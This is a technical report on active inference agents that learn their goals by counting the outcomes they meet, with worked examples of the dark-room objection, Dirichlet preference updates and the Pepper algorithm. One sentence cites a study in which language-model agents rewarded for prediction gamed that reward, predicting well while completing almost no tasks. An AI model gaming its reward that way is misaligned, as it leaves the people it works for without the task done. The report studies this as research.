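# Self-reinforcing preferences in agents that learn to prefer what they experience

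## Agents whose goals are written as probabilities

In *Active inference*, Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated agent on a frozen lake of nine squares, one with a Frisbee and one with a hole, neither of which gives any reward. The agent falls into the hole on its early attempts and heads for it on later ones. Sajid and colleagues did not regard this as a malfunction, because the agent counts the outcomes it meets and treats the frequent ones as its goal.

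That agent uses active inference, a framework that Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed to describe brains and that researchers have since used in psychiatry, robotics and machine learning. An active inference agent carries a probability model of its world, fits the model to what it observes, and picks actions that should bring its observations close to the ones it prefers. Its goals are written as a probability distribution over outcomes, rather than as the score that most artificial agents are given to maximise. An agent can learn such a distribution from data, which is how the hole became a goal for the agent on the lake. Most of the direct evidence on agents that learn their goals this way comes from small simulations like that one.

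### The model, and what counts as surprising

The agent's generative model describes, in probabilities, how hidden states of the world change and how they produce observations. The lake has 18 hidden states, one for each combination of nine locations and two possible layouts (Frisbee on square 8 and hole on square 6, or the other way round). The agent observes which square it is on and a score that is positive, neutral or negative. One table in the model gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state, and another gives the probability of moving from state to state under each action. The agent never observes the layout directly and has to infer it from the scores.

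Given such a model, every observation *o* has a probability P(*o*), and its surprise is

S(*o*) = −log P(*o*).

Surprise is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. An observation with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The term does not imply that the agent feels surprised.

Computing P(*o*) exactly requires summing over every hidden state that could have produced *o*, which is infeasible in a large model. The agent instead uses the variational free energy, which is easier to compute and never smaller than the surprise, and adjusts its beliefs about hidden states to reduce it. This is the perception half of the framework, and it does not yet specify what the agent should do.

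### A goal in the form of a forecast

To choose actions, the agent needs another distribution over outcomes, the prior preference, which researchers usually write as P(*o* | C). The more probable an outcome is under this distribution, the more the agent seeks it. To "prefer" an outcome here means to give it high probability and plan accordingly.

It is easy to confuse the preference with the model's own predictions, because papers in this field often describe an agent as "expecting" to find the Frisbee when they mean that finding the Frisbee is its goal. The two can disagree completely. An agent may predict that its present course ends in the hole while its preference puts nearly all the probability on the Frisbee, and that mismatch is what makes it change course. (An agent that only minimised surprise under its predictions would have no reason to leave a dark, unchanging room, a standard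 objection to the whole approach.)

Anyone who already has a reward function can turn it into a preference with a softmax, which exponentiates each reward and divides by the total. Say the Frisbee is worth 1 and its absence 0. Then

P(Frisbee) = e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 3.72 ≈ 0.73, and P(no Frisbee) ≈ 0.27.

Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the preference. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, multiply the reward by a number β before exponentiating. A larger β makes the preference sharper. At β = 3, the same rewards give 0.95 and 0.05. At β = 0, the preference is flat and the agent has no goal. In the lake simulations where the designers specified a goal, they set the Frisbee at +4 nats and the hole at −4, which makes the Frisbee e⁸ (about 3,000) times as probable as the hole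 under the preference.

### Scoring a plan

The agent compares plans, each a sequence of actions, by their expected free energy G, and lower is better:

G(plan) = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value).

Pragmatic value is the average of log P(*o* | C) over the outcomes the agent predicts for the plan. It is high when the plan should lead to preferred outcomes. Epistemic value is the amount by which the agent expects the plan's observations to reduce its uncertainty about hidden states. A plan has none if the agent already knows everything the plan could reveal, or if the observations would look the same whatever the truth was. (Agents that are still learning the model itself get a further bonus, usually under the name of novelty, for observations that would improve it.)

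Suppose the agent thinks the two layouts are equally likely. Plan A goes to a square where a Frisbee turns up 80 per cent of the time under either layout. Plan B goes to a square that always has a Frisbee under one layout and never has one under the other. The agent has the 0.73/0.27 preference from above, whose logarithms are −0.31 and −1.31.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a Frisbee | 0.8 | 0.5 |
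| Pragmatic value | −0.51 | −0.81 |
| Epistemic value | 0 | 0.69 |
| Expected free energy G | 0.51 | 0.12 |

Plan A's pragmatic value is 0.8 × (−0.31) + 0.2 × (−1.31) = −0.51. Plan B's epistemic value is log 2, the information gained by settling a fifty-fifty question. This is enough to make the agent choose B, even though B is less likely to get it a Frisbee. After one visit the agent knows the layout, and B's epistemic value drops to zero. If the Frisbee was there, B's total value is now −0.31, and the agent still prefers it to A. If it wasn't, B's value is −1.31, and the agent switches to A.

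With the sharp preference, +4 against −4, Plan A scores about 1.6 and Plan B about 3.3, so the agent never looks. The information is still worth 0.69 nats, but the preference now outweighs it. This matters for agents that learn their preferences, because a learned preference can start flat and sharpen with experience.

Papers also split G into risk (how far the predicted outcomes diverge from the preferred distribution) plus ambiguity (how noisy the observations are, given the hidden state). The totals are the same. Plan A's 0.51 is almost all ambiguity, and Plan B's 0.12 is all risk. This split shows that the agent is trying to *match* a distribution, which isn't quite the same as getting as much as possible of the best outcome. If the agent sees every state directly and has the 0.73/0.27 preference, a guaranteed Frisbee scores 0.31, while a plan that delivers one 70 per cent of the time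 scores 0.002, because a 70/30 spread nearly matches the preference. The agent therefore prefers the 70 per cent plan, whereas a reward maximiser would take the guaranteed Frisbee.

Da Costa and colleagues prove that the discrepancy vanishes as β grows without limit. The plan with the lowest G then also maximises expected reward, provided the agent knows how its actions change the world and its inferences are exact. However, the standard scheme for turning scores into actions considers all the plans that begin with a given action, including ones the agent would later abandon. The proof covers this scheme only when the agent plans a single step ahead. A recursive scheme called sophisticated inference, which assumes that later actions will also minimise G, is optimal over any finite number of steps.

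The choice precision, γ, controls how reliably the agent acts on its scores, whereas β shapes what it prefers. In the usual set-up, the probability of choosing a plan is proportional to exp(−γG). With the scores in the table, the agent picks Plan B about 60 per cent of the time at γ = 1, 98 per cent of the time at γ = 10, and close to half the time at γ = 0.1. Designers can fix γ, or let the agent infer it along with everything else, as Sajid and colleagues describe.

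### Three places a goal can come from

In reinforcement learning the environment supplies the goal. A number, the reward, arrives as the agent acts, and the agent learns to behave so that the numbers add up to as much as possible. Take the numbers away and a basic learner has nothing to go on. The 2019 lake study included an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and with every reward set to zero it went in circles until the 15-move limit. An active inference agent with flat preferences reached the Frisbee in 44 per cent of episodes, because epistemic value still gave it grounds to choose between plans. It was no keener on the Frisbee than on the hole, since finding either one reveals the layout. (This is not unique to active inference. A Bayesian reinforcement learner, which keeps track of its own uncertainty, also went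 on exploring and got there 40 per cent of the time.)

The designer can instead write down the preference distribution and leave it fixed, which is the normal practice in active inference. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) studied the effects of different preference distributions. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one without knowing in advance what their actions did. Some had a "hard" preference, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a "soft" one that spread it more widely. Some also had intermediate goals for each step. All ten agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about the rest of the grid than agents that had only the final goal and had to find their own route.

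Torresan and colleagues argue that specifying a preference in this way is effectively designing a reward function, and the lake results support this. The 2019 study set the reward at 100 for the Frisbee and −100 for the hole, then translated those numbers into preferences for the active inference agent. The Bayesian reinforcement learner averaged 99.8 points and the active inference agent 99.5. One tiny environment can't show how far the equivalence extends, but in both cases a person has decided what the agent is for, and the remaining difference is mostly in how that goal is written down.

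That stops being true when the preference comes from the agent's own history. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) start their agent with a uniform preference. After each episode, the agent adds what it encountered to a set of running totals (Dirichlet counts) and sets its new preference to their proportions. It uses that preference to plan the next episode, then updates it again. Nobody specifies what the agent should pursue. Such agents are a minority even within active inference. Torresan and colleagues remark that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, cite this work as an exception, and leave the learning of preferences to future research. From here on, this report covers preferences learned from the agent's own history.

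### Learning what the world is like, and learning what to want

Many of these agents also learn their world models by counting, so it is easy to confuse learning a model with learning a preference, although the two are quite different. Suppose an agent on slippery ice steps right ten times and overshoots on three of them. Its model now gives stepping right a 0.3 probability of overshooting. Suppose the same agent has also ended eight of its last ten episodes in the hole. If it learns preferences by counting, using the same arithmetic, and we ignore its starting counts, its preference now gives the hole a probability of 0.8.

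The two numbers differ in whether experience can correct them. The 0.3 is a claim about the ice, and if it is wrong, further steps will reveal the error. The 0.8 is an accurate record of where the agent has been, but it has become a goal without any further test. No observation could show that the hole was the wrong goal, because nothing in the set-up defines a right one. The agent also has far more influence over the second tally, because preferring the hole can lead it to end more episodes there, while believing the ice is more slippery doesn't change the ice.

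Learned counts about the world can also be slow to change. In another part of the 2019 study, the Frisbee and the hole changed places five times over 500 episodes. The Bayesian reinforcement learner kept counts of where the reward had been, and it needed more episodes to recover after each swap because it had a longer record to outweigh. The active inference agent with fixed preferences recovered after a single episode. Its designers had built both layouts into its model, so it only had to infer which one it was now in. The advantage came from that model, and Sajid and colleagues concede that a reinforcement learner with similar additions might have done as well.

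Both preference-learning studies separated learning about the environment from learning preferences. In the 2019 study, the researchers first let agents without preferences learn only how hidden states produce observations. Those agents covered the unexplored squares without retracing their steps, and kept finding new routes in later episodes. The hole-seeking appeared when the researchers switched this learning off and let the agents learn preferences instead. In the 2021 study, the researchers trained a neural-network world model and froze it before the test episodes, so the agent could then learn only preferences.

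An agent that learns its model and its preferences at the same time is at first drawn to every unfamiliar square, because a visit would improve the model. This attraction counteracts the agent's early preference, but it fades as the model improves, while the preference counts keep growing.

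## The dark-room objection when preferences are learned

Critics first aimed the dark-room objection at theories of the brain, in particular at the idea that everything an animal does serves to minimise surprise. The argument is short:

1. An agent acts so as to keep its surprise, averaged over time, as low as possible.
2. A dark, empty room where nothing happens is the least surprising place there is.
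3. Therefore the agent should go to such a room and stay there.

Animals don't behave like this, so either the theory or the argument is wrong. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents the problem as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark), who still disagree at the end. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) revived the objection against predictive processing, the family of brain theories that includes active inference.

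Sun and Firestone, following the philosopher Colin Klein, argue that if low surprise is all that counts, even hunger gives the occupant of a dark room no reason to get up and eat. The hunger is easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the occupant dies.

### Surprise depends on what the agent expects

The usual reply is that the room isn't the least surprising place, because surprise is relative to a model, and a creature whose model predicts food and light will find darkness surprising. Friston and colleagues distinguish the entropy of the sensory signals, H(*s*), from their average surprise for an agent with the model *m*, H(*s* | *m*). The entropy measures how much the signals vary and doesn't depend on who receives them. A dark room therefore has a low H(*s*) for every creature, but a low H(*s* | *m*) only for those that evolution or development has fitted to live there,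 such as troglophiles, which are animals adapted to caves.

Suppose a creature can sit in a dark room or go out into a garden, where it sees one of ten equally likely scenes. Its model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each garden scene 0.099. The signals in the room don't vary, so their entropy is zero, compared with 2.30 nats in the garden. But every moment of darkness has a surprise of 4.61 nats, and every garden scene only 2.31, so the creature minimises its surprise by going out.

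"Expecting" light here amounts to preferring it. In *Generative models as parsimonious descriptions of sensorimotor loops*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) treat the model in active inference as a description of what the agent wants rather than an accurate description of the world. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) uses a simulated agent to argue that the paradox comes mainly from the old belief that agents should carry accurate world models. In an agent with a separate prior preference, the 0.01 and the 0.099 belong to that preference, and the surprises are pragmatic values with the sign changed. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* concludes that prior preferences of this kind solve the problem, since a human doesn't expect to spend long in the dark, although a bat might.

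### Expectations that experience must not overwrite

The creature has a reason to leave only while the 0.01 stays low. Sun and Firestone point out that an agent can always remove a mismatch between its prediction and the world in two ways. A thirsty agent that predicts it is drinking can find water, or it can stop predicting that it will drink, which may well be easier. The reply therefore needs some predictions that evidence can't revise. Klein doubts that people have any of the right kind, because they go without water when the water is unsafe, when they are keeping a religious fast, or when they are on hunger strike. Adding these exceptions to the prediction would make it an after-the-fact description of what people do.

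Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, respond that the predictions behind action have to be optimistic. An animal holds some bodily predictions with high confidence from birth, so it may keep predicting adequate blood glucose through a famine, and therefore keep foraging. (They call this confidence "precision", which is different from the choice precision γ.) But they don't treat these predictions as absolute, and suggest that a hunger striker temporarily holds social or ideological expectations with more confidence than bodily ones.

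Sun and Firestone object in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020) that nobody can tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. Most people might hope for a feast with friends, while an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. On this view, the theory reintroduces desires under another name. That is a serious objection to a theory of the mind, but hardly to a machine whose designer openly wrote a preference into it. Klein's doubts don't carry over either, because a designer can stop the preference values from changing. If the Frisbee is worth +4 to an agent with a fixed preference, it is still worth +4 after a thousand moves on an empty square, so the usual reply to the dark-room objection works for such agents.

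*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that the dark-room problem misunderstands the word "surprise", because agents have prior beliefs that define what surprises them. In its account, these beliefs can be innate or shaped by learning. This reply to the objection is less secure when the preference comes from experience. A long stay in the dark room may erase a learned preference for light but leave an innate aversion to dehydration intact.

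### Letting time in the room count

Suppose the creature now learns its preference by counting. It starts with 100 counts, 1 for darkness and 9.9 for each garden scene, which gives the same probabilities as before. (Starting counts need not be whole numbers.) Then someone shuts it in the dark room, and every moment there adds one to the count for darkness.

| Dark observations so far | Surprise in the room | Surprise in the garden |
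|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.61 | 2.31 |
| 9 | 2.39 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 3.01 |

After nine observations, darkness is already slightly less surprising than any one garden scene. After a hundred it is far less surprising, although neither the room nor the garden has changed. If someone now opens the door, a creature that acts on surprise alone will stay where it is. The objection has a new form:

1. An agent prefers outcomes in proportion to how often it has met them.
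2. It has met darkness often enough to outweigh its other counts.
3. Therefore it prefers the room, stays there and meets darkness more often still.

In this version of the objection, an agent that has spent long enough in a dark room will stay there, though agents won't necessarily seek one out. The usual reply, that the agent doesn't expect darkness, no longer works because the agent has learned to expect it by being in the room.

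In Friston and colleagues' dialogue, Thornton considers a very similar agent, which has no interpretation of the world and takes probabilities to be the frequencies of the data it has received. He concludes that it should head for the nearest dark room and never move again. An agent that learns its preferences by counting can still have a detailed model of how the world works, because only its goals are set by frequencies. Baltieri and Buckley avoided the paradox by letting the agent's expectations be inaccurate, whereas counting makes the preference an accurate record of the agent's past.

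Learned preferences also bring back a problem that Sun and Firestone raise about pessimism. Someone going on a night out may predict that they will drink too much. If predictions fulfil themselves, this one should make them drink more, yet real people ask their friends to keep an eye on them. An agent with a separate, fixed preference avoids this problem because it can predict a bad outcome without wanting it. But an agent that learns its preference by counting the outcomes it experiences will come to prefer bad ones if it experiences enough of them.

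The loop can also strengthen a good starting preference. Suppose the creature leaves after a single dark observation and then sees 1,000 garden scenes. Darkness now has 2 counts out of 1,101, and its surprise has risen from 4.61 to 6.3 nats, so the creature is less likely to settle in the dark room than it was at the start. For the new argument to work, something must cause a long stay in the room, such as confinement, chance, or a starting preference too weak to get the agent out.

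### Where the first preferences come from

If the starting counts matter this much, something has to set and protect them. Making them larger only delays the change. With 10,000 starting counts in the same proportions, the creature needs 891 dark observations instead of nine before the room becomes less surprising than the garden. A designer could give the agent a second, higher-level preference that limits what it may learn to want. But if the agent also learns that preference by counting, a long stay in the wrong place can change it too, so it will also need protection. This regress ends only with a preference that the agent doesn't learn from its own visits.

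Natural selection can give animals preferences that experience doesn't override. A creature that learned to prefer a room without food would starve, probably before leaving many descendants. At the end of Friston and colleagues' dialogue, Clark observes that we now need to explain how we became creatures like us. Friston thinks that the same minimisation, working over evolutionary time, explains this. Clark isn't convinced that it accounts for every important feature of a mind. Friston also says that prior beliefs are themselves updated, because they are part of the model, so his answer doesn't by itself establish that any preference is immune to experience.

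Most simulated agents have no such ancestry. Sajid and colleagues suggest that outcomes an agent has learned it can achieve are suitable preferences because achievable outcomes support its viability. This argument has some force for a living animal, since nothing it has met so far has killed it. It is much weaker for an agent on the frozen lake, which can fall into the hole and begin another episode. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that the niche an agent settles into may look "reward minimising" from the standpoint of reinforcement learning. In a simulation, then, the regress usually ends with the designer, who chooses the starting counts, even if they are all equal.

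### Curiosity, and what happens when it runs out

Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) answer the objection differently in *Curious Inferences*. They argue that an agent that minimises surprise over the long run has to reduce its uncertainty about the world, so it should leave the dark room and explore, even if its prediction errors rise for a while. Expected free energy already includes this drive as epistemic value.

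Sun and Firestone reply that "the long run" could mean a day, a lifetime or the history of a species. That vagueness matters in a theory of the brain, but a simulated agent has a planning horizon that somebody chose. They also object that people replay favourite songs that can't teach them anything, and that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with little future left to predict. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that their approach may not explain rollercoaster riding and poetry reading in detail. (An agent that learns preferences by counting would replay the song because it had heard it often. It would have no such reason to take the trip.)

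The difficulty for an agent with learned preferences is that epistemic value can run out, as it did once the agent on the lake knew the layout. The novelty bonus shrinks more gradually; Torresan and colleagues split it into one term for how states produce observations and another for how actions change states. An agent can keep gaining information only about things that keep changing unpredictably.

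If the creature can't predict which of the garden's ten scenes it will see next, each look gives it 2.30 nats of information. Subtracting this from the garden's surprise gives the garden's expected free energy. After nine dark observations, the expected free energy is 0.10 for the garden and 2.39 for the room, so the creature still goes out. The room's value becomes the lower one only after 99 dark observations.

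Now suppose the scenes follow a fixed routine and the creature has learned it. The next scene tells it nothing, the 2.30 nats disappear, and nine dark observations are again enough. So epistemic value makes the switch take eleven times as long in an unpredictable garden, but gives no protection in one the creature knows by heart. (When exploration stops in general depends on the learning rule and on how strictly the agent follows its scores.)

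Curiosity can even start the problem, because it gives the agent a reason to look inside a dark room it has never entered. What it observes there stays in the counts after the agent is no longer curious about the room.

### What a quiet world allows

Another reply is that the real world keeps changing. In Friston and colleagues' dialogue, Friston argues that animals avoid surprise by anticipating change, and that selection in a changing world has given them models which predict that they will move around. An animal can't count on its room staying dark, empty and safe, because food runs out and predators arrive.

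This reply depends on the environment's volatility, meaning how often it changes while the agent acts. If nothing changes, the reply gives no reason for the agent to leave the dark room. Friston comes close to accepting this when he says that dark-room agents can exist wherever creatures can survive indefinitely in dark rooms. Simulated environments often change too little for the reply to work. On the frozen lake, for example, the Frisbee and the hole changed places only when the researchers swapped them.

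If the garden keeps producing new scenes while the room stays dark, the agent has few counts for those scenes, so it finds them more surprising and the room more attractive by comparison. But new scenes also give the agent more to learn, which draws it outside. More volatility in the garden could therefore lengthen or shorten the agent's stay in the room, depending on whether the extra surprise outweighs the extra epistemic value.

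Even if a light came on in the room, the agent might go and look for another dark one, because after a thousand dark observations it has learned to prefer darkness rather than that particular room.

### Familiar, safe and predictable

*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as a cluster of related concerns rather than a single argument. For agents with learned preferences, at least these claims need separating:

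- Drift toward the familiar means that an agent comes to favour outcomes it has often met.
- Drift toward the safe means that it comes to favour outcomes that keep it intact, by some standard that doesn't depend on its history.
- Drift toward the trivially predictable means that it comes to favour places where the next observation is almost certain.

Friston and colleagues conflate these properties when they write that harvesting predictable signals keeps us to "well-trodden paths" among the variables that underwrite our existence. This is reasonable for an animal in the surroundings it evolved in, because the places it knows well are mostly ones where it can survive. Outside those conditions, an agent can know a place well without being able to survive there.

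| Case | Familiar | Safe | Trivially predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dark room without food, on the first visit | No | No | Yes |
| A dark room that meets every bodily need, on the first visit | No | Yes | Yes |
| A dangerous road with changing traffic, driven every day | Yes | No | No |
| The garden with unpredictable scenes, after many visits | Yes | Yes | No |

Sun and Firestone describe a dark room that meets every bodily need, with equipment such as an intravenous drip and a thermostat. They call it the Homeostatic Room, and they think most people would still leave. If they are right, safety and predictability together aren't enough to explain what people want.

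Counting outcomes directly supports only the drift toward the familiar. The counts don't measure safety, as the agent that headed for the hole illustrates. Predictable outcomes also aren't necessarily useful. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) rewarded language-model agents for predicting their next observation. Under one common training method, some ended up making near-perfect predictions but completing almost no tasks. However, those agents were following a reward and didn't learn preferences by counting.

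Counting can still favour predictable places indirectly, because a constant place puts all its counts on a single outcome. Suppose an agent starts with one count for darkness and one for each of ten garden scenes, then spends 1,000 moments in each place. Darkness now has a surprise of 0.70 nats and each garden scene 2.99. An agent that acts on surprise alone will choose the dark room, although it knows both places equally well. If the scenes are unpredictable and the agent also values the information in them, the garden's score falls to 0.69, nearly the same as the dark room's.

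### What an experiment would have to show

A researcher could test for drift toward the familiar by randomly assigning identical agents to one of two equally dark and harmless rooms and keeping them there for different lengths of time. The rooms would need a visible mark to distinguish them, since the agents would otherwise count the same darkness in both. When the doors open, the agents should choose the room they have lived in, and more reliably after longer stays. They will also have a better model of that room, which could affect their choice. To check this, the researcher can copy only the preference counts into agents that have never lived in either room. If those agents make the same choice, the learned preference is responsible.

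Testing for drift toward safety requires a measure of harm that is separate from the counts, such as damage or lost battery charge. The researcher should also give the agent more experience of a harmful place than of a harmless one, so that familiarity and safety favor different choices. If the agent still chose the harmless place, that would be evidence that it prefers safety. The researcher has to control the number of observations in each place, because harm can affect the counts by ending visits early. The agent might then prefer the safe place only because its visits there lasted longer.

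To test for drift toward the trivially predictable, the agent should see the darkness of a constant room and each of a varied garden's ten scenes equally often, which means spending ten times as long in the garden. Equal time in each place isn't enough, because the room's counts all fall on one outcome while the garden's are split among ten. With equal counts per outcome, an agent that acts only on the surprise of its counted outcomes should be indifferent, and one that also values information about unpredictable scenes should choose the garden. If the agent still chooses the room, something other than the counts is drawing it toward predictability.

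## How visited states are turned into preferences

An agent that learns its preferences by counting repeats one short calculation after every episode. Suppose it moves freely among a kitchen, a hall and an attic, and starts with one count for each, so it has no favourite. In its first episode it spends seven steps in the kitchen, two in the hall and one in the attic. It then does the following:

1. It adds a fixed amount, α, to a room's count for every step it spent there. With α = 1, the counts go from (1, 1, 1) to (8, 3, 2).
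2. It divides each count by the total, 13, which gives preferences of about 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15.
3. It plans the next episode with these preferences, and afterwards adds the new visits to the same counts.

If *c*ᵢ is the count for outcome *i*, and *n*ᵢ is the number of times the agent met that outcome during the episode, the update is

*c*ᵢ ← *c*ᵢ + α*n*ᵢ,

and the expected preference is

P(*i* | C) = *c*ᵢ / (sum of all the counts).

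The counts take their name from the Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole sets of proportions. With counts of (1, 1, 1), it treats every possible division among the three rooms as equally likely. With (8, 3, 2), it concentrates around 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. *pymdp* (2022), which describes a software library for active inference, calls these values "pseudocounts", since the starting values stand for observations the agent never made.

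Agents usually make these updates at the end of an episode because learning is supposed to run on a much slower timescale than perception and planning, as *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) explains. The agent's goal therefore stays the same throughout an episode, and what the agent does in that episode can affect its goal only in later ones.

### How the counts affect the next plan

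The planner works with the logarithms of the preferences. The kitchen's advantage over the hall is

ln(8/13) − ln(3/13) = ln(8/3) ≈ 0.98 nats.

For the agent to choose the hall, the hall must offer at least 0.98 nats more epistemic value than the kitchen. Settling a question with two equally likely answers there is worth only 0.69 nats, so the agent would still go to the kitchen. A question with three equally likely answers is worth 1.10 nats, which is enough. For the attic, the required advantage is ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

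If the agent already knows the house and always picks the best plan, it spends all ten steps of the second episode in the kitchen. Its preference for the kitchen is only 0.62, but the planner scores each step separately, and the kitchen scores highest at every step. The counts become (18, 3, 2), the preference for the kitchen rises to 0.78, and its advantage over the hall grows to 1.79 nats.

Sajid and colleagues wrote in 2019 that matching a preference distribution means spending time in each state in proportion to its probability under that distribution. The agent in the house would do that if it chose its plans with a choice precision of γ = 1, because it would then pick the three rooms with probabilities 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. If it always took the best plan, it would spend all its time in the room to which its preferences assign a probability of 0.62.

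### The Pepper algorithm

In 2021, Sajid and colleagues applied this update to agents that see images, using an algorithm they call Pepper. They first train and freeze its world model, a neural network that compresses images into hidden states and predicts the results of the agent's actions. Every preference count starts at 1.

Pepper then runs two loops. In the inner loop, the agent generates random action sequences at each time step, uses the world model to predict where they would lead over the next 15 steps, and acts on the sequence with the lowest expected free energy. It also stores its experience. The outer loop runs once per episode and applies the count update to the stored experience. In the main experiments, agents ran for 50 episodes.

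Sajid and colleagues wrote two versions of the planning score. One learns preferences over reward observations:

G = −E[log P(*r* | C)] − (information about hidden states) − (information about the model).

Here E is an average over what the agent predicts for the plan, and *r* is a reward category, such as the kind of tile the agent is standing on. The word "reward" is misleading, because the agent isn't told that any category is good. It treats *r* as just another observation and has to learn a preference for it.

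The other version learns preferences over hidden states:

G = −E[log P(*o* | *s*)] + E[log Q(*s* | plan) − log P(*s* | D)] − (information about the model).

The first two terms are the ambiguity and the risk. The risk here compares the states predicted for the plan, Q(*s* | plan), with the learned preference over states, P(*s* | D).

Suppose the agent in the house always sees which room it is in and has nothing left to learn about the model. In the state version, a plan that is certain to lead to the kitchen scores 0.49, and one that is certain to lead to the hall scores 1.47. A plan whose predicted outcomes are split 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15 scores zero, because it matches the preference exactly. The reward version gives the same totals if the reward category is simply the room. The uncertain plan's score is then a pragmatic term of 0.93 nats minus the 0.93 nats of information the agent expects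 to gain by seeing where it ends up.

*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) presents both forms and treats them as approximately equal when the agent's inferences about hidden states are accurate. Pepper's two versions can still lead to different behaviour, because one attaches preferences to hidden states and the other to reward categories, which are much coarser.

Less obviously, the state version also favours plans with uncertain outcomes. If the agent has no idea where an untried plan leads and gives each room a probability of one third, the plan's risk is only 0.18, which is lower than the risk of a certain trip to the favourite room. Torresan and colleagues found this effect in agents with fixed preferences and no intermediate goals. These agents sometimes gave low risk scores to unfamiliar plans that failed the task. Torresan and colleagues see the effect as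 an implicit form of curiosity, since trying the plan teaches the agent where it leads.

That correction depends on the agent still learning its world model, which a Pepper agent no longer does. The final term in both scores also depends on this learning. It is a bonus for how much the agent could learn about the model, which Pepper estimates from the disagreement among five versions of part of the network. Because the network is frozen, visiting a place can't improve the model's predictions about it, so the bonus can persist after many visits.

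### Reading a preference off the counts

The 2021 study is somewhat unclear about how Pepper converts counts into preferences. The main text describes Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a set of proportions at random from the Dirichlet distribution and plans with them. According to the appendix, the reward version uses normalised counts, as in the house example.

The difference between normalising and sampling matters most when the counts are small. With counts of (8, 3, 2), normalising always ranks the kitchen first, but about one random draw in 18 ranks the hall above it. So an agent that samples will sometimes go to the hall even when it has no epistemic reason to. After the second episode, the counts are (18, 3, 2), and only about one draw in 5,000 ranks the hall above the kitchen.

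Sajid and colleagues also give a formula for the average *logarithm* of the preference, which accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the proportions. With this formula, the kitchen would lead the hall by 1.09 nats after the first episode, compared with 0.98 for normalised counts. The two figures converge as the counts grow.

### What counts as the same outcome

A designer first has to decide which experiences the agent will count together. Suppose the kitchen and hall have white walls, the attic has wooden ones, and the agent counts wall colours. After the first episode, white has 10 counts and wood has 2, giving preferences of 0.83 and 0.17. The kitchen and hall both add to the white count, so the agent has no reason to favour one over the other.

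Preferences over observations apply to every place that looks the same, as with the creature's preference for darkness, but an agent with preferences over hidden states can prefer one of two places that look alike if its world model distinguishes them. Pepper's state preferences depend heavily on the model because Pepper counts states drawn from the model's forecast, which the model makes before taking the latest observation into account. A poor forecast adds counts for a state the agent wasn't in. Sajid and colleagues warn that a poor model may leave Pepper's preferences misaligned with what the agent observes. Da Costa and colleagues describe a similar problem in agents that learn which observations each state produces, where an agent that misidentifies the state adds counts for the wrong one.

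On the frozen lake, Pepper used four reward categories, but its hidden states had 50 dimensions with 64 categories in each. The network forms the hidden-state categories during training, so they have no names like "hole" or "Frisbee" that would tell a designer what the agent has learned to prefer.

More categories also make a preference look weaker. Suppose α = 1 and all 50 steps of an episode fall into one category. With four categories, that category's preference is 51/54, or 0.94. With 64 categories, it is 51/114, or 0.45, because each category adds a starting count of 1 to the total. In both cases, its log preference exceeds that of any unvisited category by ln 51, or 3.93 nats, so a preference of 0.45 among 64 categories can influence a choice between two outcomes as strongly as a preference of 0.94 among four.

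More importantly, having few categories makes different experiences indistinguishable. Most of the lake's tiles are neutral, so an agent that counts tile types will count mostly neutral tiles almost wherever it goes. Sajid and colleagues concluded from their experiments that preference learning needs a rich set of categories to produce distinct behaviour.

### How quickly preferences form

The size of α determines how much the agent's first experiences matter. The same ten steps in the house give these results:

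| α | Counts after one episode | Preferences | Kitchen's advantage over the hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4, 1.4, 1.2 | 0.48, 0.28, 0.24 | 0.54 nats |
| 1 | 8, 3, 2 | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | 0.98 nats |
| 10 | 71, 21, 11 | 0.69, 0.20, 0.11 | 1.22 nats |

If the agent kept visiting the rooms in the same proportions, it would eventually reach almost the same preferences at any α. With α = 0.2, it would take 50 episodes to reach the preferences that α = 10 produces after one. But an agent that acts on its preferences may start visiting the rooms in different proportions, so a large α gives chance visits in the first episode more influence over the second.

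The effect of α depends only on its size relative to the starting counts. Setting α to 0.2 with starting counts of 1 has the same effect as setting it to 1 with starting counts of 5. In the 2019 study, Sajid and colleagues started the preference counts at 1 and the counts for learning how states produce observations at 5. All else being equal, the same amount of experience would therefore change the agent's preferences more than its beliefs about the world. The 2021 study doesn't give a value for α, so it is hard to predict from the description of Pepper how soon the agent should develop a preference.

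Whatever the value of α, each visit changes the preferences less as the total grows. With α = 1, one more step in the attic would raise the attic's preference by 0.06 after the first episode, but by less than 0.001 after a hundred similar episodes. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) notes that accumulating counts makes an agent's beliefs increasingly entrenched unless something like forgetting counteracts it, and the same arithmetic applies to preferences.

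### One preference, or one for each time step

Pepper pools all the steps of an episode into a single preference. The agents in the 2019 study instead learned a separate preference for each time step, so they could prefer one outcome early in an episode and another later.

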